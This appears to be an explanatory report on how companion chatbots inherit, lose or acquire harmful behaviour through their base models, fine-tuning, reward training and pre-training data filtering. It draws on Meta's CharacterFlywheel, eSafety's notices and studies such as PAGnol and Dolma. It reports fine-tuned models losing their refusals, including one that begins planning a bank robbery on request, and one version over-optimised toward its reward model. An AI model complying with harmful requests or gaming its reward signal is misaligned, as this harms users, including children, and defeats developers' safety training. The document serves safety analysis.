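# Base Model Provenance and Inherited Safety in Companion Chatbots

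## How companion chatbots are built from existing models

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product marketed for friendship, emotional support, romance or entertainment. Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi are among the best known, and Meta offers similar chatbots inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A user picks or writes a character with a name and a personality, then chats with it. The replies come from a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

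Most companion companies adapt a model that somebody else trained instead of training their own from scratch. When a companion chatbot writes sexual or dangerous text, or refuses to, the cause may therefore be the original developer's data, the companion company's changes, or both. Finding the cause for a given product requires knowing its provenance, which is the documented or tested history of its weights and the data used to train them. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model and that training adjusts. A product's lineage is the chain of models from the first one to the one in the product.

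### One product, step by step

Companion chatbot companies publish little about how they train their models. Meta is a partial exception. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's user-created characters, which opened to the public in July 2024.

The process starts with pre-training, the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Microsoft AI (2026) listed books, academic papers, news and multilingual text among the pre-training sources for its model MAI-Thinking-1. Meta's characters derive from Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta also releases for others to download. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues any text it receives in the same style, whether that text is a recipe or an erotic story. Microsoft AI said the early stages of training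 gave its model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but did not specify how it should behave.

Post-training is the further training that the original developer uses to turn a base model into an assistant. The developer usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training often follows, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. It uses pairs of answers to the same message and shifts the model towards the answer that people preferred. Many developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring model rates them. Post-training includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers report the effect of this training as a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, or as an attack success rate, the share of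 harmful test requests that it complies with.

A companion developer normally enters the chain after this, by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model and needs a great deal of hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two small matrices, B and A, so that the adapted model uses W + BA. Because B and A contain far fewer numbers than W, LoRA needs much less hardware. The developer can keep the addition as a separate file or merge it into the weights.

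Meta's team started from what Nie and colleagues call "the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint", a saved copy of a model with 70 billion weights. For supervised fine-tuning, they combined conversations from internal testers and real users, safety examples, examples of tool use such as image generation, fixes for particular failures, and the data Meta had used in Llama 3.1's post-training. They then ran a short round of direct preference optimization, which they treated as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning.

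RL needs a score for every reply, and at this point human judgement enters. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. Let x be the context (the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far), y_c the reply that the annotator chose and y_r the one that the annotator rejected. The reward model r gives each reply a number, and training minimises

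−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss is about 0.69 if the two replies score the same and about 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher. After training on many pairs, the reward model gives high scores to the kind of reply that annotators found engaging, and RL then makes the chat model more likely to write such replies.

Users also influenced training more directly. The team trained classifiers to predict what a user would do after a given reply. It kept two predictions, whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples for the next version. User behaviour was too noisy to serve as the main reward. Many of the prompts for each new round also came from real conversations with earlier versions.

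Even in this well-documented case, models other than the deployed one shaped the product. The deployed model started from Llama 3.1 70B, and so did the main reward models. Meta also kept a parallel series of models with 405 billion weights. It never deployed these but used them to write candidate replies, and added the best-scoring ones to the smaller model's training data. Some of a Meta character's behavior may therefore come from a larger model.

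In week-long controlled tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and up to 19.4% for depth (how much active users interacted with them). The exception, version 12, was optimized too far toward the reward model, producing replies that scored better with it than with people. On user traffic, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

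Engagement training can also affect refusals. Meta's annotators routinely marked whether a reply was a false refusal, in which the model declined a harmless request. On user traffic, the rate of false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions. Because this rate covers only harmless requests, it does not show whether the model also became more likely to answer harmful ones.

The persona prompt is one of two further layers around the trained model. It is a block of text that the product places before the conversation, giving the character's name, traits and instructions, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Training can also give a model a personality. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, this "character training" was the only method in its comparison that changed the weights, and it held up better against other changes. In practice, the prompt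 and the training work together. Between versions 2 and 8 of its model, Meta cut the share of replies that broke the character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%, so the later model followed whatever users wrote in a character description more closely.

The other layer consists of filters, which are separate classifiers that check the user's message before it reaches the model and the model's reply before it reaches the user. Meta's system automatically rejects unsafe messages and replies, and it blocks the creation of a character that fails any required safety rule. A refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the chat model, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether a product behaves safely because its model does or because a filter catches the model's unsafe replies.

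### Two uses of "base model"

Developers use "base model" in two senses. The strict sense is a model fresh from pre-training. Microsoft AI uses the term in roughly this way, although it includes a phase of "mid-training" with extra science, mathematics and code. The loose sense is whatever model a developer starts from, which is often a finished assistant that has already learned to refuse some requests. The difference matters for safety because a strict base model, unlike an assistant, has no refusal training to lose.

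From here on, "base model" has only its strict sense, and "starting model" means the model a companion developer begins with, which may be a base model, a post-trained model or someone else's fine-tune. Meta's case shows why both terms are necessary. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B as both a base model and a post-trained assistant, so "the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint" could mean either. Whichever version the team started from, the characters received some of the assistant's training, because the team mixed Llama 3.1's post-training data into its own.

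### What four companion services run on

The best evidence on which kinds of model other companies use is *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026 by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. The report covers Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent the four companies legal notices asking how they had protected children between July and September of that year. eSafety can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply with such notices. One question asked each company to list the models in its service as of 30 September 2025 and sort them into types.

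eSafety defined four types. A proprietary model is one that a company developed and trained for exclusive use in its own products. A commercial baseline model is the original, unmodified version of a model that its creator released commercially. A commercial fine-tuned model is a commercial release that has already had fine-tuning. A community fine-tuned model comes from members of an open platform such as Hugging Face, a site where people share models, who fine-tuned it and posted it for reuse.

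| Service | Proprietary | Commercial baseline | Commercial fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | none | 52% | 15% |
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | none |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | none | 17% |
| Chub AI | none | none | none | 100% |

No service relied entirely on its own models, and Chub AI had none. Chub AI told eSafety that it had further fine-tuned 56% of its community models. At least three parties have therefore trained each of those models: whoever pre-trained it, the hobbyist or group that fine-tuned it, and Chub AI. eSafety pointed out that a company using outside models may not know what data went into them or how others fine-tuned them.

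These percentages count every model in a service equally, regardless of how much it is used, and they include image generators, text-to-speech models and the models that moderate content. At Chai, eSafety judged that 67% of the models were not text, image or video models. Chai also sends messages that its classifiers flag to a separate model trained to refuse them, and that model counts as much as the one that writes ordinary replies. So the 44% for Chai does not mean that 44% of its conversations run on a proprietary model. eSafety did not publish the total number of models in each service, but the totals seem to be small. Nomi's shares are all multiples of one sixth, which would fit a service with six models, each worth about 17 percentage points.

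The figures also rely on the companies' own answers, which eSafety did not test. The companies classified their own models, and the definitions overlap. The post-trained Llama 3.1, for example, could count as a commercial baseline model because it is the unmodified version its creator released, or as a commercial fine-tuned model because its creator fine-tuned it. Differences in labelling may explain some of the contrast between Nomi, with 67% baseline models, and Character.AI, with none. Readers cannot check this because eSafety asked for each model's name and version but published only the types.

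"Proprietary" is the most misleading of the four labels, because a company can own a model without having chosen most of its training data. When eSafety asked how Nomi screened the data used to train its proprietary model, the company answered that "we do not do any initial training (pretraining)" and described its checks on fine-tuning data instead. Nomi could fine-tune a model that another company had pre-trained, keep the result to itself and still meet eSafety's definition of proprietary, which stresses ownership and exclusive use. That would be unsurprising for a company with seven employees. eSafety wrote that companies are fully responsible for their proprietary models, including the training data, but someone else chose the text on which Nomi's model was first trained, and the public record does not identify them.

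Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosts one of its proprietary models and runs that model's safety mechanisms.

These services commonly train their models on users' conversations, a practice Meta documented in detail. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they fine-tuned their models on individual and collective chat histories; Chub AI did not. Chai advertises a collection of more than four billion messages between users and bots.

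### Character.AI's change of models

Character.AI used to pre-train its own models. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded the company, which opened a public beta in 2022. Its in-house model family was called Kaiju, according to AI Engineer's *Character.ai*, a short company profile.

Character.AI began to rely more on third-party models in 2024, the year Google hired back its founders and took a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology. In an August 2024 statement, which the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, the company said that its founders' goals had once required it to pre-train its own models. It said that many more pre-trained models had since become available, and that it would make "greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own" and put more of its resources into post-training.

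By 2025, Character.AI relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand. He told Wired that the company had done a lot of work to move away from building its own models, Futurism reported. In August 2025, the company released its software for full fine-tuning of very large models, and its post about the release named DeepSeek V3 as an example.

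Character.AI's switch was probably not complete. A third of the models it reported to eSafety for the end of September 2025 were still proprietary, and the company described how it had screened the initial training data for most of them, which suggests that it was still using some models it had built itself. Still, a Character.AI transcript from 2023 and one from late 2025 may come from unrelated model lineages, even if the character has the same name and description. Tracing behaviour in the product to its source therefore requires knowing the date of the conversation.

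Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). On 2 December it named a winning bidder for its platform, including its AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), so the models may soon have a new owner.

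## Inherited, eroded and introduced behaviour

When Character.AI moved from its own models towards DeepSeek and Llama, it changed its starting models and probably its fine-tuning data too. If explicit replies had become more common afterwards, the timing alone would not have shown which change caused the increase. Saying that a behaviour came from the starting model means that a different starting model would have behaved differently after the same fine-tuning.

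### Three definitions

F(B, D) is the model produced by fine-tuning a starting model B on data D, where F is the training procedure, including the method, learning rate and number of steps. For a given harmful behaviour, h is the share of a model's replies that show it on a fixed set of test messages, with the same persona prompt and no outside filters.

- Inheritance is h(F(B₁, D)) − h(F(B₂, D)): the starting model changes and the data stay fixed.
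- Introduction is h(F(B, D₁)) − h(F(B, D₂)): the data change and the starting model stays fixed.
- Erosion is h(F(B, D)) − h(B), when this is a rise and lost refusals caused it.

Subtracting the base model's result from the fine-tuned model's is not enough to establish erosion. Fine-tuning on an empty dataset leaves the base model B unchanged, so erosion has the same form as an introduction effect measured against an empty dataset. We therefore can't tell from the difference alone whether the model lost its refusals or learned a new habit from its data.

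The clearest cases of erosion involve fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. The model's attack success rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% over three runs. The fine-tuned model would begin planning a bank robbery on request. Alpaca does not teach this, so the best explanation is that fine-tuning eroded the model's refusals. If a companion developer fine-tunes on sexual chat logs instead, a similar rise could come from eroded refusals, newly introduced behaviour or both.

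Those three runs differed only in their random seed. Across all the model and dataset pairs that Cao and colleagues tested with LoRA, the median gap between the highest and lowest of three seeds was 5 percentage points, and the largest was 26. A single run per starting model is therefore weak evidence of inheritance unless the difference is large. A fair comparison also has to hold the fine-tuning procedure F fixed along with the dataset D, because full fine-tuning of the same Llama model on Alpaca and two similar datasets gave attack success rates of 54% to 84%, against 34% to 59% with LoRA.

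### Capability and disposition

A model's capability is what it can produce when pushed, and its disposition is what it tends to produce in ordinary use. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call dispositions "propensities" and give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the probability of success at a task is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the same function as in the loss for Meta's reward model.

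Here θ is the model's level, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. More capability always helps. For a propensity, each task has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the probability of success is proportional to

σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

which is high only between the limits. Flirtation in a companion fits this second curve. A romance character that never flirts disappoints the adult who chose it, while one that flirts with everybody will do so with a child who wanted help with homework.

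Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that existing tests often confuse propensity with capability or with refusals. They wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits. The same confusion can affect h, because a low rate of explicit replies might mean that the model writes such text badly, seldom turns to the subject, or refuses. On ordinary messages, h reflects disposition, but it comes closer to capability on messages that press for explicit text, although a refusal can still hide what the model can write. The term "inherited" therefore needs a qualifier, since a product may inherit the capability without the disposition.

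A starting model can also pass on its safeguards. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three assistants on the same role-play data. The assistants' refusal rates on one test fell from between 98% and 99% to 76%, 88% and 93%. A developer who compared only the refusal rates of the starting models would have missed this difference in how well their refusals withstood fine-tuning.

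### What a penalty for drifting implies

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they began with, which they call the reference model. For a conversation x, let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives reply y, π(y|x) the probability after training, and r(x, y) the reward for that reply. Training then aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

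E is the average over the trained model's own replies. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are; it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β determines how much extra reward justifies moving a given distance from the original model (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022).

The best possible π follows in two steps. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

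−β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

Now let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies, and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution, π*. The objective becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), and KL is never below zero, so the maximum is at π = π*:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

This kind of training reweights replies that already have some probability under the reference model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) presents the formula as a generalised Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

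Suppose the reference model answers a certain kind of message with an explicit reply 2% of the time. If all explicit replies get one reward and all other replies get another, training multiplies the odds of an explicit reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward for explicit replies minus the reward for other replies. With r/β = −3, the odds shrink by a factor of about 20, and the probability falls to 0.10%. With r/β = +2, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, and the probability rises to 13%. The table adds a second reference model that starts at 0.2%.

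| Reference model's rate | r/β | Rate after training | Chance of at least one in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 2% | 87% |
| 2% | −3 | 0.10% | 9.7% |
| 2% | +2 | 13% | almost certain |
| 0.2% | none | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | −3 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | +2 | 1.5% | 77% |

Even after a twentyfold cut, a user who receives 100 replies, which is not many for a companion app, has nearly a 10% chance of seeing an explicit one. A million replies at that rate would include about a thousand explicit ones. Getting the first model's 100-reply risk under 1% would require r/β of about −5.3. These calculations assume that replies are independent. In a real chat, one explicit reply makes another more likely because the model continues the existing conversation, so at the same average rate, fewer users would see explicit replies, but in longer runs.

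Training multiplies both reference models' odds of an explicit reply by the same factor, so the roughly tenfold gap in odds remains whether training rewards or penalises such replies. But the gap in percentage points changes from 1.8 before training to 11.6 when training rewards explicit replies and 0.09 when it penalises them. A difference between starting models that looks negligible in a cautious product may therefore be large in a romantic one.

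### Where the formula stops applying

The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which practical algorithms only approximate. Still, real reinforcement learning seems to work largely by selecting among outputs the original model could already produce. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a text where this training had most changed a model's choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). With one training method, only about 5% of the new top choices had a probability below 1% in the original model, and with another almost none did.

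Very rare behaviour is harder to classify. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that a reply with zero probability before reweighting still has zero afterwards. Language models give almost every reply some tiny probability, so in practice it matters whether the reply ever turns up during training to be rewarded. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9%, one that began at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples still never produced it after training.

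Clay and colleagues trained a model on a hard mathematics problem that it solved about 4% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised its success to 10%, whereas rewarding each correct step raised it to 92%. A reward model that scores every reply of a companion chatbot for engagement also gives partial credit. Training could therefore, in principle, move a character by small, individually rewarded steps towards replies that its starting model almost never gave, although the experiments covered only quotations and mathematics.

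The larger exception is supervised fine-tuning, which need not include a penalty for drift. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught copies of one model the same new tasks by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At equal skill on the new task, the supervised copies had lost more of their older abilities. The reinforcement-learning copies stayed closer to the original, even without an explicit drift penalty, because they learned from the model's own replies. Supervised training can move a model arbitrarily far from the original, depending on the answers it imitates.

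Distance from the original model predicted the losses better than the choice of training method. In a small image-labelling experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even smaller losses than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found a simplified setting in which supervised training forgets less. This gives companion developers a reason to examine their dataset, since answers written in a style far from the starting model's own will pull it further from that model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure refusals, so applying their results to safety is an inference.

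Meta applied reinforcement learning last, after two other kinds of fine-tuning. If that stage followed the formula, π_ref was a model Meta had already altered, and the formula would be of little use in estimating how much of Llama 3.1's original behaviour remained.

### Hard cases

A hypothetical starting model writes explicit text only on request, and a developer fine-tunes it to flirt. It complies with 90% of direct requests both before and after fine-tuning, but its rate of explicit replies to ordinary messages rises from zero to 20%. Neutral fine-tuning data would have left that rate at zero. The data therefore introduced a disposition, while the capability came from the starting model. Nothing eroded, because the model had no refusals on this subject to lose. If another starting model, which writes explicit text poorly, reached only 5% after the same fine-tuning, 15 of the 20 points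 would also count as inherited. The 20 points measure the effect of the data and the 15 points measure the effect of the starting model, so they need not add up to a total.

A strict base model has never learned to refuse, so its erosion is zero by definition, however harmful the finished companion is. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on romance chats and gets explicit replies to 30% of test messages, while fine-tuning the post-trained assistant from the same family on the same chats gives 12%. The 18-point gap is inheritance, most likely because the assistant had already learned to refuse before fine-tuning. An audit that looked only for erosion would pass the companion built on the base model, even though it is the worse product. The developer could introduce safeguards by adding refusals to the fine-tuning data, much as Meta did when it mixed Llama 3.1's post-training data into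 its own.

Some harms appear only with a particular combination of starting model and fine-tuning data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on school mathematics problems and, separately, on programming tasks. The table gives attack success rates, and those for the fine-tuned models are averages over three runs.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After mathematics data | After programming data |
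|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 28.4% | 9.0% |

Replacing Llama with OLMo raises the rate by 28 points with the mathematics data but lowers it by 30 points with the programming data. The effects of the starting model and the dataset depend on each other (a statistical interaction), so neither accounts for a fixed share of the harm. Testing only one of the two datasets would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The mathematics data did little harm to any of the other seven models, so a dataset's good record with some models does not guarantee that it is safe for another.

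The result also tests the reweighting formula. If each dataset multiplied the odds of compliance by a fixed factor, the dataset with the larger factor would do more damage to both models. Instead, the mathematics dataset did more damage to OLMo and the programming dataset did more to Llama. However, these were supervised runs, where there was little reason to expect the formula to hold.

### From training text to companion replies

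A common argument runs: the base model saw such text, so the companion will produce it. Written out in full, it has five premises.

1. The pre-training corpus contained text of this kind.
2. Training on that text gave the base model the ability to write more of it.
3. The ability survived post-training and fine-tuning.
4. The finished companion tends to use the ability in ordinary conversation.
5. The product's filters let the results through.

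Records of the corpus, where they exist, show whether it contained the text. Experimental evidence supports the inference that exposure to a kind of text contributes to a model's ability to handle it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the corpus made a model worse at both generating and recognising toxic text.

Harmful behaviour learned in pre-training could also plausibly survive safety training. The Llama model that began planning a robbery after training on 1,600 harmless examples must have kept most of what it needed to do so through Meta's refusal training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pre-training behaviour, because the pre-training corpus is so much larger than the safety data. In the paper's tests, models trained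 on more safe examples deteriorated faster when they were then trained on a few unsafe ones, and the decline later levelled off. That pattern fits a return to old behaviour, but the unsafe examples could have introduced some of the harm themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a rise in harmful behaviour after training on harmless data.

The premise about ordinary conversation most needs evidence, because it infers what a model tends to do from what it can do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to it in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pre-trained small models on clean web text with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. With 10% of the data from 4chan, the base model scored 49.5 on one test, against 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. After direct preference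 optimisation, the model exposed to 4chan was the less toxic of the two, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. Li and colleagues explain that the exposed model had formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training could suppress more easily.

The experiment shows that a model exposed to more toxic text in pre-training can end up less toxic after later training. It doesn't show that explicit pre-training data make companions safer, because it tested toxicity rather than sexual content and its models had only a billion weights. Later training in the experiment reduced toxicity, whereas a companion developer who rewards flirtation increases sexual content, and a distinct internal representation of that content might make the increase easier too. A companion's tendencies therefore have to be measured on the finished model.

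Filters have to be tested separately, because they differ between products and can change without retraining. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they fine-tune on users' chats, so a companion may have learned to write explicit replies from those chats rather than from its base model's corpus. Such replies are therefore not reliable evidence of what the corpus contained.

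## Sexual and harmful text in pre-training data

Researchers can examine some pre-training corpora directly. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by 200 to 300 terabytes a month. Its crawler collects pages regardless of content, including pornography sites, sex adverts and erotic stories. Forum posts and books add more sexual text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared the sources that make up the Pile, a widely used public corpus, and found that its books were substantially more profane and sexual than the rest.

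### How much of the web is sexual

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, looked for sexual text in a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's late-2020 snapshot. The full snapshot held 2.6 billion pages, and the sample contained 5,835,339 after filtering by language. They compiled a list of words and phrases from adult websites and counted how many appeared on each page.

They also tested a popular quality filter, which scores each page with a small language model trained on good text such as Wikipedia. The score is the page's perplexity,

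exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1})), where N is the number of words and p is the probability the small model gave to each word.

A low perplexity score means the page reads like Wikipedia. Luccioni and Viviano split their pages by perplexity into three groups of equal size, called high, middle and low quality. The last column shows the share of all sexual pages that fell in the low-quality third, which can be calculated from their figures because the groups are equal in size.

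| Listed words or phrases on the page | All pages | High-quality third | Low-quality third | Share of such pages in the low-quality third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% | 56% |
| 3 or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| 10 or more | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |

Discarding the low-quality pages would therefore remove nine in ten of the most sexual pages, but also a third of the corpus. It would remove a much smaller share of pages with a single match, many of which are probably news or health pages. It would also do little to lower the rate of hate speech, which one detector found on 5.77% of high-quality pages and 5.66% of low-quality ones.

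Perplexity measures style, so a perplexity filter can catch pornography sites, which tend to be badly written, but might well miss a polished erotic story. The Pile's books scored above average on a different quality filter despite their sexual content. This weakness matters particularly for companion chatbots, because fiction with dialogue is probably the web text closest to role-play.

The percentages are rough because Luccioni and Viviano found no second method to check their word count against, and a word list misses sexual writing that avoids the listed words. The percentages are also for an unfiltered archive from 2020, and developers usually filter the archive before training on it.

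### What each kind of filter misses

The filter that needs the least computation checks only a page's address. Many developers use UT1, a public blocklist that sorts websites into categories such as adult content, malware and phishing. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model for phones, used it to exclude adult sites, among others. *FLUX* (2026), a recent recipe for preparing web text, drops every page whose domain is on UT1 and then searches the remaining addresses for words on three further lists, the loosest of which requires two matches. UT1 removed 0.26% of the text, and the three word searches together removed less than another 0.1%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's more recent open model, describes a similar search for banned words in the addresses of 252.6 billion documents, which removed roughly 1% of them.

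Those shares include malware and other unwanted sites, so the sexual share is smaller. An address filter cannot catch an explicit story on a general blog or forum if the address doesn't indicate sexual content.

Word lists filter pages by their text. The original version of C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl, dropped any page containing even one word from a public list of obscenities. This method removes a sexual-health page that uses one listed word but keeps abusive or sexual text written in ordinary vocabulary. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked C4 for toxic language with a lexicon, which flagged 0.01% of documents, and a trained classifier, which flagged 5.75%. The true figure is hard to know because the classifier flagged a whole document if it judged a single sentence toxic, and some of those sentences will have been false alarms.

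Classifiers are more flexible, but someone has to choose a threshold. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token English corpus also from the Allen Institute, documents this choice unusually well. The team used labelled online comments to train one classifier for hate speech and another for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content, then deleted every web sentence that scored above the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. The stricter threshold generally gave better models, but the team chose 0.4 because it needed the text. Because the filter deletes single sentences, it also leaves the rest of an explicit page in place.

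The Dolma team used existing labels to filter Reddit posts. It discarded posts that users had marked "over 18" when posting, along with everything from 26,123 banned or NSFW forums, including any forum where more than 10% of posts were tagged NSFW. This probably catches sexual text that a classifier would miss, but few websites label their pages this way.

### What developers disclose

Most developers publish far less. *Dolma* surveys what the makers of leading models had disclosed by early 2024. OpenAI had said that it removed erotic content from GPT-4's corpus with word lists and classifiers. Meta appeared not to have filtered Llama 2's corpus for toxicity, preferring to deal with toxic output in later training. The survey found almost no disclosures about Anthropic's Claude.

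The survey predates Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, two of the models that companion companies have used or named, so a developer has to check each model's own report. Even good documentation is incomplete. For example, the *Olmo 3* report gives the share of documents that the address filter removed, but a developer can't tell from that figure how much sexual text remained.

The companion companies Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they had run classifiers over the initial training data of most of their proprietary models, but an outsider cannot estimate from their answers how much the classifiers missed. Character.AI said its methods did not produce an error rate, and Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low.

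### PAGnol: explicit text from a greeting

The clearest published case of a corpus causing trouble comes from *PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone et al., 2021), which describes a family of French models from LightOn and its academic partners. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, more than any earlier French model of its kind. The team first trained on OSCAR, a corpus of Common Crawl pages that a classifier had identified as French, with no further filtering for quality.

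While testing the model, the team noticed that it produced offensive and explicit text even when the prompt didn't call for it. The prompt "Bonjour je suis" ("Hello I am") often led to pornography. The team switched to CCNet, a corpus of nearly the same size that is filtered with the perplexity method described above to keep only pages resembling Wikipedia. They released the small and medium models trained on OSCAR for research only.

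The case shows that a base model can produce sexual text from an innocent opening. That may seem odd, because an audit that Launay and colleagues cite put explicit content at only 0.5% of French OSCAR. But a base model continues a text according to where such openings usually lead. Let s be the explicit share of the corpus, and suppose the greeting is k times as common in explicit text as in other text. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would then continue the greeting with explicit text in a share of cases equal to

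sk / (sk + 1 − s).

With s = 0.5%, the share rises from 0.5% at k = 1 to 33% at k = 100. Nobody measured k for this greeting, but it could plausibly be high, because people often introduce themselves in sex adverts and on webcam pages, as companion characters do in chats. A corpus-wide percentage can therefore badly understate the risk in companion conversations.

It is less clear how much the change of corpus helped. Launay and colleagues gave no rate of explicit output for either corpus, and promised a fuller comparison in a later version of the paper. OSCAR and CCNet also differ in much more than sexual content, because the perplexity filter removes spam and broken text as well. The models' vocabularies also differed slightly, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the removal of pornography alone. The team acknowledged that the new models could still produce toxic text.

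Quality filtering does not reliably make models less toxic either. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that keeping only the most polished web pages made models more likely to write toxic text. A classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites chose the pages. Its bias toward book-like prose may be part of the reason, although the researchers could not fully explain the result.

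Standard tests would not have exposed PAGnol's problem. Neither the French question-answering test nor the news summarisation test used a greeting as a prompt. On question answering, the medium-sized OSCAR model gave exactly the right answer 37.1% of the time, against 36.8% for its CCNet counterpart. The CCNet model was better at summarising news.

### The case against heavy filtering

Filtering out whole documents can lower a model's capability. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* removed documents from C4 at several toxicity thresholds and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset. The strictest threshold removed 39% of the documents and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7% on average, while the mildest removed 2% and made almost no difference. Some of the loss may come from having less text. The Dolma team, which deleted sentences instead of documents,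 found that stricter filtering generally helped. The effect therefore depends on how a developer filters, and neither experiment tested the fiction or emotional conversation that companion chatbots need.

Removing books from the Pile lowered toxic output by about 6%, one of the larger reductions from dropping any single source, but it also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. A companion developer would probably lose more, because novels are full of the dialogue and characterisation that companion chatbots depend on.

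Base models trained on heavily filtered data were worse at recognising toxic text, even after being trained to recognise it, so a companion company that builds its message filter from such a model may also end up with a weaker filter.

Filters also delete harmless text by mistake. The lexicon used in *What's In My Big Data?* has a separate category for inoffensive mentions of minority identities, and a filter that matched every word in the lexicon would remove ordinary writing by and about those groups. Toxicity classifiers make similar errors with neutral text. People ask companion chatbots about contraception, consent and coming out. If filtering left little except pornography on these subjects, a model trained on what remained would be worse than one trained on both kinds of text.

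One surprising argument is that some exposure to such text makes later correction easier. Li and colleagues found that their models trained on 4chan posts became less toxic after preference training. They also tried other corrections, including steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on the same test.

| Correction | Clean corpus | 10% of corpus from 4chan |
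|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

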